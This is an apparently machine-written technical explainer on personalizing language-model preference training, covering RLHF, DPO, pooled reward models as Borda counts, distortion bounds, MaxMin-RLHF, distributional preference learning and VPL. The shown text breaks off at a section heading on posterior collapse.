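# Personalizing language models to users with conflicting preferences under distribution shift

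## How language models learn preferences and what personalization changes

A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and researchers call it a policy when they view it this way. Personalization makes the policy depend on who is asking, so two people can send the same question and get different answers. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) defines a personalized model as one whose response depends on the user's own data as well as the query. The data may be the user's profile, past conversations, writing or ratings.

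The usual way of training an assistant starts from a different assumption, that one scale of better and worse holds for everybody.

### Learning from choices

A model that has only been pretrained on internet text often continues a question instead of answering it. Developers turn it into an assistant in several stages, called post-training. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, updated September 2026) lists three kinds: instruction fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers; preference fine-tuning, which shapes style and other qualities that people find easier to recognise than to define; and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Personalization mostly concerns preference fine-tuning, for which the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that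 can follow instructions, collect people's choices between its responses, fit a reward model to those choices, and adjust the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

The recorded choices are called preference data. Typically, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks one. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, but developers still kept only which response was preferred before training. Developers of consumer chatbots collect the same kind of data by showing users two drafts and asking which is better. A choice shows only that one response was preferred to the other, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong.

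Suppose a school-leaver asks an assistant how to choose a college. One response deals with cost and financial aid, the other with academic reputation. A reward model gives each response y to the prompt x a score, r(x, y). To connect scores with choices, developers usually adopt the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the odds of choosing one response over another depend only on the difference between their scores:

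P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

If the financial-aid response scores 2 and the reputation response scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person picks the financial-aid response. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the person picked the financial-aid response and 1.31 if they picked the other one, regardless of who the person is.

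The final step trains the policy to write responses that score well. A reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, though, and it has learned from a limited set of responses. A policy that wanders far from that set can find text that scores highly and that nobody would want. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model π₀, and charge the policy π for moving away from it. The policy maximizes

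average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the KL divergence measures how differently the two models spread their probability, and β sets the price. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the charge. It keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The policy that does best under this objective has a simple form:

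π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose only the two college responses were possible, and the reference model gave the financial-aid response a probability of 20%. If that response scores 2 and the other scores 1, a β of 1 raises its probability to 40%, a β of 0.5 to 65%, and a β of 0.1 to more than 99.9%. With a small β, a response that 73% of people would choose can therefore become the one that almost everybody gets.

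Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, solves the formula for the reward. The reward equals β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and so cancels in any comparison of two responses to it. Developers can then put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the policy directly on the recorded choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Standard DPO keeps the single scale for all users.

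### Adding the user

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which one user prefers a formal response and another prefers a casual one. A pooled reward model, which learns a single scale from everyone's choices without knowing who made them, scores the two responses about equally and satisfies neither user.

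On paper the remedy is one extra letter. A personal reward model replaces r(x, y) with r(x, y, u), where u stands for the user. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, state the goal as one policy for each user, the one whose responses score highest on average under that user's reward. In practice these policies can be a single model that receives different information about each user. The rest of the machinery carries over. The Bradley–Terry formula now applies within each user, and the best policy becomes

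π(y|x, u) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y, u)/β)

In the college question, suppose one student's scores are 2 for financial aid and 1 for reputation, and another student's are the reverse. With β at 0.5 and the same reference model, the first student gets the financial-aid response 65% of the time and the second gets it 3% of the time. A pooled model trained on equal numbers of choices from both would score the responses equally and leave the policy at the reference model's 20%. The student who needs to know about cost would then mostly read about reputation.

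Preference data do not show how one user's reward compares with another's. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions predict the same choices, and lead to the same best policy, whenever they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. When the reward also depends on the user, that amount can vary between users as well. Two students whose responses both score 2 are therefore not necessarily equally pleased. Weighing one user's loss against another's requires a standard from outside the preference data.

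To make use of u, a developer needs information about the user, a way to act on it, and a test of whether acting on it worked. Information about any one user is scarce. According to Lambert, the reward model behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from 33,000 prompts, and no individual supplies anything close to that. Xie and colleagues write that one person's interactions are often too few for meaningful learning, and suggest drawing on groups of users with similar preferences. A developer can also reduce the data needed by making the personal part of the model very small, such as a user vector, a short list of numbers that represents one user's preferences. In the design that *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on, all users share the same reward directions and differ only in the weight they put on each.

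The system can use the information by adding it to the prompt (as the memory features of commercial assistants do), by changing the model's weights, or by steering the choice of words during generation. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as a cycle in which the system stores a user's preferences, uses them to generate and score responses, and updates both the stored preferences and the policy from feedback.

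*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests personalization with response pairs in which one user's stated needs decide which response is better. Reward models with no information about that user still pick the right response 70–75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because most people also like much of what one person asks for, such as clear structure and usable advice. An accuracy of 75% is therefore no evidence of personalization by itself. The relevant measure is the gain over the same model without the user's information. *Personalized RewardBench* attributes the remaining gap to perfect accuracy, more than 20 points, to personal preferences. This probably overstates their role, since any mislabelled pairs and any general weakness in the reward models would also contribute to the gap.

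### Error, conflict and variation within one person

Suppose the preference data for the college question contain 100 choices, 70 for the financial-aid response and 30 for the reputation response. The Bradley–Terry model turns this split into a score difference of 0.85, but quite different situations could produce the same split.

Perhaps everyone prefers the financial-aid response and some of the choices are random errors. For example, an annotator near the end of a shift might click the left-hand response without reading the right-hand one. In that case, averaging over more data will reduce the effect of the errors.

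Alternatively, 70 people might always want the financial-aid response and 30 might always want the other. This is a stable conflict between users, such as when one colleague wants every answer in two lines and another wants the full explanation. No single response is best for all of them. Averaging hides this conflict, and more anonymous data of the same kind will only make the model's estimate of 0.85 more precise.

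The same person can also want different things on different occasions. Someone who asks for a brisk summary of a contract at work may want a patient, chatty reply about a sick dog that evening. A fixed profile fails in one of these cases because the system also needs to know the occasion. The person's identity and the occasion are both examples of hidden context, which is information that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model.

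*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which is disagreement caused by lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, from signal, which is disagreement that arises when annotators must draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several annotators compared each pair of responses. Excluding pairs on which everyone was indifferent or nearly so, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of these disagreements that the researchers examined by hand, differing tastes in length contributed to 38% and 44% of cases. For example, annotators split over a 356-word reply and a 53-word reply to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Mistakes in the responses,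 which one annotator may catch and another miss, accounted for 14% and 24%.

Sorting causes like this takes judgement, and three of the researchers reached only moderate agreement when they labelled 50 fresh examples from each dataset (a Cohen's kappa just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect). Even so, carelessness looks like a poor explanation for most of the disagreement among the people who judged the pairs. These data cannot distinguish conflict between people from variation within one person, because they show how several people judged each pair but not whether any of them would choose the same way next week.

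Studying how preferences change requires following the same users over time. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of how assistants can tell a changed preference from a corrupted memory, followed forty people through four to six sessions over two to three weeks. After each session, participants labelled every preference extracted from their conversation as genuine, temporary, context-specific or incorrect. Guan and colleagues report that most existing studies instead treat a user's explicit preferences as constant across contexts, because the alternative is complicated to implement. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) offers some support for treating preferences as constant. Of 1,554 trajectories in real users' engagement with categories of content, 77% showed people returning to the same category, 13% faded, and 1% were short-lived spikes. But the analysis covered only sustained trajectories, which biases the result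 towards stability, and an interest in cooking can last for years while the preferred kind of recipe changes.

### When use differs from training

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Four kinds can affect a personalized assistant.

Population shift is a change in who the users are, such as when an assistant trained on the preferences of paid annotators is later used by fifteen-year-olds for homework. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and it is still unknown whether their choices carry over to ordinary users.

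Prompt shift is a change in what users ask. For example, a system that has recorded a user's choices only on recipes and emails may have learned that the user prefers short answers, but that preference may no longer hold when the user asks about a diagnosis.

Response shift is a change in the responses that the reward model scores, and it occurs when the policy changes after the preference data are collected. For example, annotators might compare short, plain paragraphs, but the assistant might later write long answers with headings. The reward model then has to rank pairs of long answers even though its training data included no such comparisons. Training itself causes this shift because it is meant to change the policy. The KL penalty limits the shift by keeping the policy close to a reference model. However, *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) allows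 the reference model to differ from the one that wrote the responses in the preference data, in which case the penalty does not keep the policy close to what the annotators saw. Lambert's book therefore advises collecting comparisons from the current family of models.

Preference drift is a lasting change over time in what one user prefers. For example, a beginner may want every line of code explained, and a year later want only the code. *HorizonBench* (2026) draws on psychological research which finds that preferences shift with experience, roles and life events, and that people partly construct them in context. *CAPTURE* distinguishes drift from a context switch, in which a user holds two preferences at the same time in different domains. It also describes recurring drift, in which a user moves back and forth between two earlier preferences. Without a record of the occasions on which each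 preference applied, recurring drift looks much like a context switch.

Personalization makes the first of these shifts routine. One new user hardly changes the population that a pooled reward model serves, but every new user is a small population shift for a personal reward model. To handle that shift, the system has only that person's adaptation data, which is a few choices or texts.

A developer first decides whether one answer could serve users who disagree, since a good shared answer avoids the extra work and loss of privacy that come with personalization. If no shared answer will do, the developer chooses a way to model each user's reward, collects the user choices that the model requires, and uses it to give different users different responses. After launch, the system has to handle users and prompts that were missing from the training data, as well as people whose preferences vary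 or change. The developer then has to test whether personalization makes users better off and set limits on what a user's preferences may affect.

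## Deciding whether one answer can serve conflicting users

Users who disagree can sometimes share one answer without losing much. A pooled reward model is a poor way to find that answer because it ranks responses by how often people choose them, regardless of how much each choice matters to them. A developer who compares personalization only with the pooled model's top-ranked answer may therefore credit personalization with gains that a better shared answer would also bring.

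### What a pooled reward model learns

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what developers get when they fit the Bradley–Terry model to choices that depend on hidden context, such as the identity of the person choosing. They prove that the fitted scores put the responses in order of their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. The Borda count of a response is the average probability that it beats the alternatives:

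BC(a) = (1/m) · Σ_b p(a, b)

The sum runs over all m responses, and p(a, b) is the share of choices that go to a when people compare it with b. A response's comparison with itself counts as one half.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of responses drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real preference data are limited, and annotators often see only two responses to a prompt, so the theorem describes an idealized version of training.

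The proof rests on a property of the best fit. Training can no longer improve the scores when, for every response a,

Σ_b σ(s(a) − s(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

where s(a) is the fitted score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if it meets every response once, and the right side is the number it actually gets. All responses face the same list of opponents, and the predicted number of wins rises with a response's own score. A response that wins more often must therefore have a higher score.

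Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that a response's Borda count is its percentile in each user's own ranking, averaged over users. A percentile reflects how many other responses the user likes less, but not how much less, so the Borda count ignores the strength of preferences.

In their example, a company's assistant helps students with college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they like responses that mention the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the assistant learns in training to leave the grant out.

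Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of users are high-income and 20% are low-income. Omitting the grant information is worth 1 to a high-income user and 0 to a low-income user, while including it is worth 0.9 to a high-income user and 1 to a low-income user. If all users choose the response that is worth more to them, 80% of choices favour omission, and the pooled model scores omission ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 above inclusion. But omission has an average utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, while inclusion has 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92. Inclusion is therefore the best single answer, but the pooled model ranks it lower, and with a small KL penalty coefficient β the trained policy would almost never give it. Giving each user the answer worth more to them would raise the average to 1.00.

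In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on combined preferences serves a hypothetical average user who matches no real person well. That can happen, but in the college example the pooled ranking suits 80% of users perfectly and gives the other 20% nothing.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled order matches the order of average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to the value of every response. Lapses of attention may come close to meeting this condition, but income does not, because it changes the value of one response far more than the value of the other.

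They also checked the theorem on simulated choices between alternatives numbered from 0 to 1. Alternatives below 0.8 had a utility equal to their number for everybody. Those from 0.8 upwards had a utility of twice their number half the time and zero the other half, so average utility kept rising with the number. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count rather than average utility. The Borda count ranks an alternative at 0.9 level with one at 0.4, because the one at 0.9 loses almost every comparison half the time.

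### Why it matters which responses people compare

With only two responses, the Borda count picks the majority's choice. With three or more, the winner can depend on which other responses are compared. Suppose 60% of users rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. If annotators compare only A and B, A wins with 60% of the choices. If they compare all three pairs equally often, A gets 60% against each of the others, while B gets 40% against A and 100% against C. The Borda counts are then 0.57 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.30 for C, so B wins even though no user's preference between A and B has changed.

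No single set of scores can reproduce all three results. With C's score set to zero, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55, which implies that 58% of users would choose B over A, when in fact 60% would choose A. Including C in the comparisons reverses the order of A and B, even though C is nobody's favourite. Developers usually sample the responses for comparison from a model, so a new model that writes more responses like C could change whether the reward model scores A or B higher.

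The pooled order can also differ from the majority's choice in a pair. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the first response has a utility of 10 for 60% of users and 0 for the rest. The second has a utility of 3 for 90% of users and 1 for the rest, and the third has a utility of 2 for everyone. In each pair, most users choose the response with the higher average utility. But the second response gets the highest Borda count because 90% of users prefer it to the third, even though its average utility is 2.8 and the first response's is 6.

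The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with A, B and C, A loses to B if everyone chooses honestly. If just over a third of the users who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall below A's and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues take this incentive from voting theory and give no evidence that annotators act on it. To exploit it, annotators would need to care about the resulting model and know roughly how others choose. Paid annotators may have little reason to care, but customers of the college assistant are shaping a tool they use themselves. If each user's choices affected only the answers that user gets, nobody would gain by misreporting.

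These difficulties are related to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one shared ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The shared ranking is consistent, so if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the shared ranking.
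- The shared order of A and B depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the condition about A and B, as the example with C shows. Gârbacea uses Arrow's theorem to argue for personalization, but grants that its formal conditions do not transfer directly to RLHF, because the theorem is about rankings of separate options and RLHF fits continuous rewards to probabilistic choices. She concludes more modestly that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral between values, which seems right. The theorem does not show that every shared answer is bad. It also applies only to rules that use rankings alone, so it would not constrain a developer who could compare how much different users gain. In the college example, such a developer would include the grant information.

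### Choosing a better shared answer

A developer who keeps one policy for everyone still has to choose its objective. The table shows what different objectives would mean in the college example, leaving out the KL penalty.

| Aim | Answers that include the grant information | Utility for high-income users | Utility for low-income users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the pooled ranking | 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
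| Match the share of users who prefer each response | 20% | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| Do the best for the worst-off group | 91% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Maximize average utility | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Give each user their preferred response | Low-income users only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

**Average utility.** One aim is to pick the response with the highest average utility, but people's choices alone do not reveal which one that is. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two imaginary populations. In both, one response is worth 0 to everybody. The other response is worth 3 to half of the first population and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In the second population, it is worth 1 to half the people and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Choices split evenly in both populations, so no amount of choice data would tell a developer which population they had. A model fitted to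 ratings by least squares does learn the average, but the developer would then have to assume that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's.

Choices can carry some information about strength of preference if people choose less consistently when they care less. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume this in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. In their model, each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number k (β in their notation). A large k means choices follow utilities reliably. They suggest a k of about 4.6, at which a user would pick the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time.

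This changes the college example. With k at 4.6, high-income users choose omission only 61% of the time because their preference is slight, while low-income users choose inclusion 99% of the time. Omission gets 49% of all choices, so the pooled model narrowly ranks inclusion first. With k at 10, omission gets 58% and ranks first again. The harm in the example therefore depends on high-income users acting consistently on a slight preference.

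Gölz and colleagues then ask how much average utility a training method can lose. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over all possible populations. If each user supplies one choice, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible responses. At a k of 4.6 this comes to 2.34, so in the worst case users could have had 2.34 times as much utility on average. The proof uses a population in which a small minority values one response at 1 and the others at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and the others at slightly more. The right group sizes make every comparison split evenly, which hides the valuable response.

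Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this bound. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a head-to-head vote. In the example with A, B and C, it would choose A whether or not C was included. It would still omit the grant information if users always chose their preferred response, since omission wins that vote 80 to 20.

RLHF has weaker guarantees. If nothing limits how far the policy may move from the reference model, its distortion is at most the square of the bound for NLHF, or about 5.5 when k is 4.6. Gölz and colleagues construct cases with such a limit in which the distortion grows exponentially with k. In these cases, the compared responses are very different from those the reference model tends to write, and they leave open what happens when the two match. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis. These figures are worst cases, not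 estimates of the loss in any deployed assistant.

**The worst-off group.** *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) trains the policy to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. The method needs data showing which choices came from the same user, but it doesn't need group labels. It starts with several reward models, assigns each user to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its assigned users, and repeats both steps. At each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

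In the college example, this aim produces a policy that includes the grant information 91% of the time, giving both groups a utility of 0.91. The policy withholds the information from one low-income user in eleven to spare high-income users a small inconvenience. This balance also requires a common scale for both groups' utilities, which preference data cannot provide.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews, with 80% of simulated users preferring positive reviews and 20% preferring short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short positive ones. The conflict here is mild because a short positive review suits both groups.

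In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated the annotators, who were split into two groups. When the groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large as the second, and to 42%, worse than guessing, when it was ten times as large. With equal groups, the clustering step sorted all users correctly after four rounds.

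GPT-4 also compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with those of the model they started from. For one pair of groups, MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% of comparisons by the first group's standards and 60% by the second's. Training with a single reward model led to 56% and 52% when the two groups contributed equal amounts of data, and to 55% and 45% when the second group was outnumbered ten to one. Two other pairs of groups showed the same pattern. Much of the minority's loss therefore came from the imbalance in the data, which a developer could also correct by reweighting. MaxMin-RLHF's remaining eight-point advantage for the second group is about four answers out of 50.

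**A distribution of scores.** Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a range of scores in place of a single one. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and variance v, and the probability that someone chooses A over B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(v_A + v_B))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large variance suggests that people value the response very differently for reasons the model cannot see. A cautious developer can then rank responses by a low quantile of their scores, so that a response some people would hate loses to one that everybody finds acceptable.

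With correct distributions, this rule would include the grant information, which is worth at least 0.9 to everyone. But choices between the two college responses would not be enough to learn those distributions, because the formula gives an 80% split whenever the expression inside Φ equals 0.84, whichever response has the larger variance. Learning which of the two divides people requires comparisons with other responses.

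The researchers tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When a developer combines the two parts, the standard becomes hidden context. The original prompts revealed the standard, so the researchers used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the dataset by the opposite one. They then counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one in 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

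| Reward model | Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by low quantile | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten score levels, ranked by mean | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
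| Ten score levels, ranked by low quantile | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from ranking by the lowest 1% of the estimated distribution. Ranking by the mean did worse than the standard model. The method did detect the hidden context. In the bell-curve version, the visible text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. However, the relabelling made the conflict stronger than it was in the original dataset, and the researchers tested only reward models, not chatbots trained with them. A wide distribution also shows only that people disagree, not which users want which response.

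*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model can reflect disagreement. An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable views in a single answer. A steerably pluralistic model can adopt a particular perspective on request, and personalization is one way to choose that perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives different answers in the same proportions as the population would.

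Matching the population suits a model that simulates a survey, but it is a poor way to give advice. As the table of aims shows, a college assistant that matched the population would tell only one in five low-income users about the grant. Presenting several views works better here, because a paragraph on financial aid adds little reading for other users. It works less well when users disagree about the form of the answer, such as its length, because a reply with both a short and a long version is too long for users who want a short one.

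### When personalization is worth attempting

Personalization is worth attempting when users would get clearly more value from their own best responses than from the best shared answer, and when the system has information that predicts which users want which response.

The first condition limits how much personalization can improve on a shared answer. In the college example, perfect personalization raises average utility by 0.08, from 0.92 to 1.00. The gain over the pooled model's answer is 0.20, but 0.12 of that comes from choosing a better shared answer, which requires no information about individual users.

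A developer can estimate this gap by asking a sample of users to rate the same few responses, then subtracting the average rating of the best single response from the average of each user's top rating. If ratings are noisy, the average top rating will be too high, because a response can come top partly by luck. To avoid this, the developer can collect ratings twice, using the first set to pick each user's favourite and the second to score it. Repeated ratings also help to separate stable conflict between users from variation in one person's ratings.

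For the second condition, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the work on distortion to policies that can see which groups a user belongs to. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, varying the answer by group does no better on average than giving everyone the same random mixture of answers, so the worst-case bound is unchanged. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response and the policy is free to give it, the group's distortion can approach 1, where there is no loss compared with the best single policy for that group.

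Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They simulated one choice per person for training and held out some people's ratings for testing. The overlapping groups included ones defined by age, coffee expertise and working from home. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08 when the policy could use group membership and 1.28 for NLHF, which served everyone the same mixture. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so the shared policy was worse for that group than no training. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, so the gain may be larger than a developer would get from whatever user information is available.

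Even with informative data, the assistant will guess wrong about some users, and these errors can lower utility by more than personalization raises it. Suppose the college assistant misjudges the income of a fraction e of users in each group. Average utility is then 1 − 0.28e, which exceeds the shared answer's 0.92 only if the assistant is right about more than 71% of users in each group. Being right about more than 71% of users overall is not enough. An assistant that treated everyone as high-income would be right about 80% of users, but its average utility would be 0.80, the same as the pooled model's.

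The assistant does better if it considers how much harm each mistake does. With these utilities, it should omit the grant information only when the chance that the user is low-income is below one in eleven, or about 9%. If it knows nothing about the user, that chance is 20%, the same as in the population (as long as the population stays the same), so it should include the grant. Personalization is useful here only if the assistant can identify some users for whom the chance is below 9% and the developer is willing to let a guess about income decide who hears about financial aid.

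## Learning a reward model for each user

To give two groups of students different college advice, an assistant needs a personal reward model, r(x, y, u). The simplest approach is to train a separate reward model on each person's choices. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) tried this with simulated users in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and it needed about 25 times as much data from each user as a model that shared most of its parameters across users. Someone who would answer ten questions for an assistant is unlikely to answer 250.

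Practical designs learn almost all of the reward model from the whole population and fit only a small part to each user. That part can be a vector that a neural network infers from the user's choices, a few weights on shared features, or a written description of the user.

### Inferring a hidden user vector

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) models the differences between users as a hidden variable. Its method, VPL, needs only preference data that show which choices came from the same person, without labels for age, income or taste.

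VPL has two trainable parts, an encoder that turns a few of a user's choices into a user vector z and a decoder that uses z to score new responses. A pretrained language model first turns each prompt x and response y into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The encoder combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in each comparison, then merges the comparisons with an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each one. It outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every entry of z. The system samples z from the normal distributions with these means and standard deviations, then joins it to the embedding of a new response. The decoder takes both and returns the score r(x, y, z). The Bradley–Terry formula turns these scores into P(A chosen over B | z), the probability that a user with that vector chooses A over B.

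Suppose a student has twice preferred answers about living costs to answers about campus life. A well-trained encoder places her near other users who chose the same way, and the decoder scores the financial-aid response roughly as those users would. For a student who has made only one ambiguous choice, the encoder should return wide bell curves, because many kinds of user could have made that choice.

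Ideally, training would maximize the probability of each user's choices, averaged over every possible z. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a neural network, so VPL maximizes a substitute:

average of ln P(choice | z) − λ · KL(q(z | the user's choices) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the distribution the encoder produces, and p is the prior, a bell curve that describes user vectors before the system has seen any choices. When λ = 1, the expression is a lower bound on the log probability that training would ideally maximize. In practice, developers tune λ.

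The KL term charges the encoder for every departure from the prior. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the charge for one entry of z is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero if the encoder returns μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every user. Returning μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.82, which is worthwhile only if the information about the user improves the predictions enough to offset it. The penalty keeps different users' vectors in one region, so a new user's vector is likely to be close to those the decoder was trained on.

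The encoder also has to represent a user consistently when given different sets of their choices. On larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues had to repeat each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the user's other choices.

### Putting users' scores on one scale

The differences between scores can be much larger for one user than for another, for reasons that have little to do with how much each user cares. If a user's recorded choices are perfectly consistent, the training loss keeps falling as the differences grow, so the final size of the differences depends partly on when training stops.

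This causes trouble when the developer trains one policy for all users. Suppose two students both prefer the financial-aid response, but the reward model scores it 10 points above the other college response for the first student and only 1 point above it for the second. If the reference model gives the financial-aid response 20% of the time and β is 0.5, as in the earlier example, the policy gives it to the first student more than 99.9% of the time and to the second 65% of the time. Scores on the larger scale also dominate the training of the shared policy.

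Poddar and colleagues replace each raw score with the average probability that the user would choose the response over a sample of others:

r̃(A, z) = average over B of P(A chosen over B | z)

Every converted score lies between 0 and 1. If the sample contains only the two college responses, the first student's scores become 0.75 and 0.25, and the second student's become 0.62 and 0.38. The gap between the first student's scores was ten times the second student's gap before conversion, and is about twice as large afterward.

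The converted score is a Borda count computed from one user's preferences, so it still does not measure how much the user gains from a response.

The conversion worked best of several options in a simulated maze where users wanted a robot to go to different places. Dividing each user's scores by their average failed badly, while dividing by the maximum gave reasonable results. The experiments with language models tested only the reward model, so they do not show how much the conversion helps a policy that writes text.

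### VPL's results on text

For a simple test called Pets, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Two types of simulated user both liked birds most and rabbits least, but one type preferred cats to dogs and the other preferred dogs to cats.

A harder test, UltraFeedback-P, used a public dataset in which each response has separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Each simulated user always chose the response rated higher on one of these qualities. One version had two types of user, one choosing by helpfulness and the other by honesty, and another version had all four types. The table shows how often reward models built on GPT-2, a small early language model, predicted the user's choice.

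| Reward model | Pets, all pairs | Pets, cats against dogs | Two user types | Four user types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 94.9% | 63.3% | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| Distributional preference learning | 95.0% | 70.6% | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| VPL | 100% | 100% | 74.8% | 61.5% |

With the larger Llama 2 7B, VPL reached 76.4% accuracy on the two-type version, compared with 47.2% for the pooled model, though each figure comes from a single training run.

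The pooled model scores 50% on the two-type version because Poddar and colleagues removed every pair on which the two types agreed, so whenever a shared ranking is right for one type, it is wrong for the other. In ordinary use, people agree about many responses, so the gain from knowing the user is smaller. On Pets, for example, the gain was 37 points for the pairs that divided users and 5 points for all pairs.

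The user's task was also easier than ordinary conversation, as it resembled a short survey with a fixed list of questions. The encoder saw up to eight choices from a pool of 100 comparisons for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. Every question distinguished the types in the two-type version, but some questions in the four-type version could not separate a particular pair of types, which helps explain the lower accuracy there.

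VPL still beat the other models when a quarter of the survey answers were reversed at test time. When half were reversed, the answers contained no information and VPL fell to the level of the pooled model. When all users had the same preferences, VPL did no worse than the pooled model, scoring 77.2% against 77.0%.

The weight λ was zero in the UltraFeedback-P runs, so these results show that an encoder can tell types of user apart, but not that the penalty towards the prior helps it do so. VPL later trains its policy on user vectors drawn from the prior. Without the penalty to keep real users' vectors near the prior, the policy may be trained on vectors unlike those of any real user.

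### Posterior collapse

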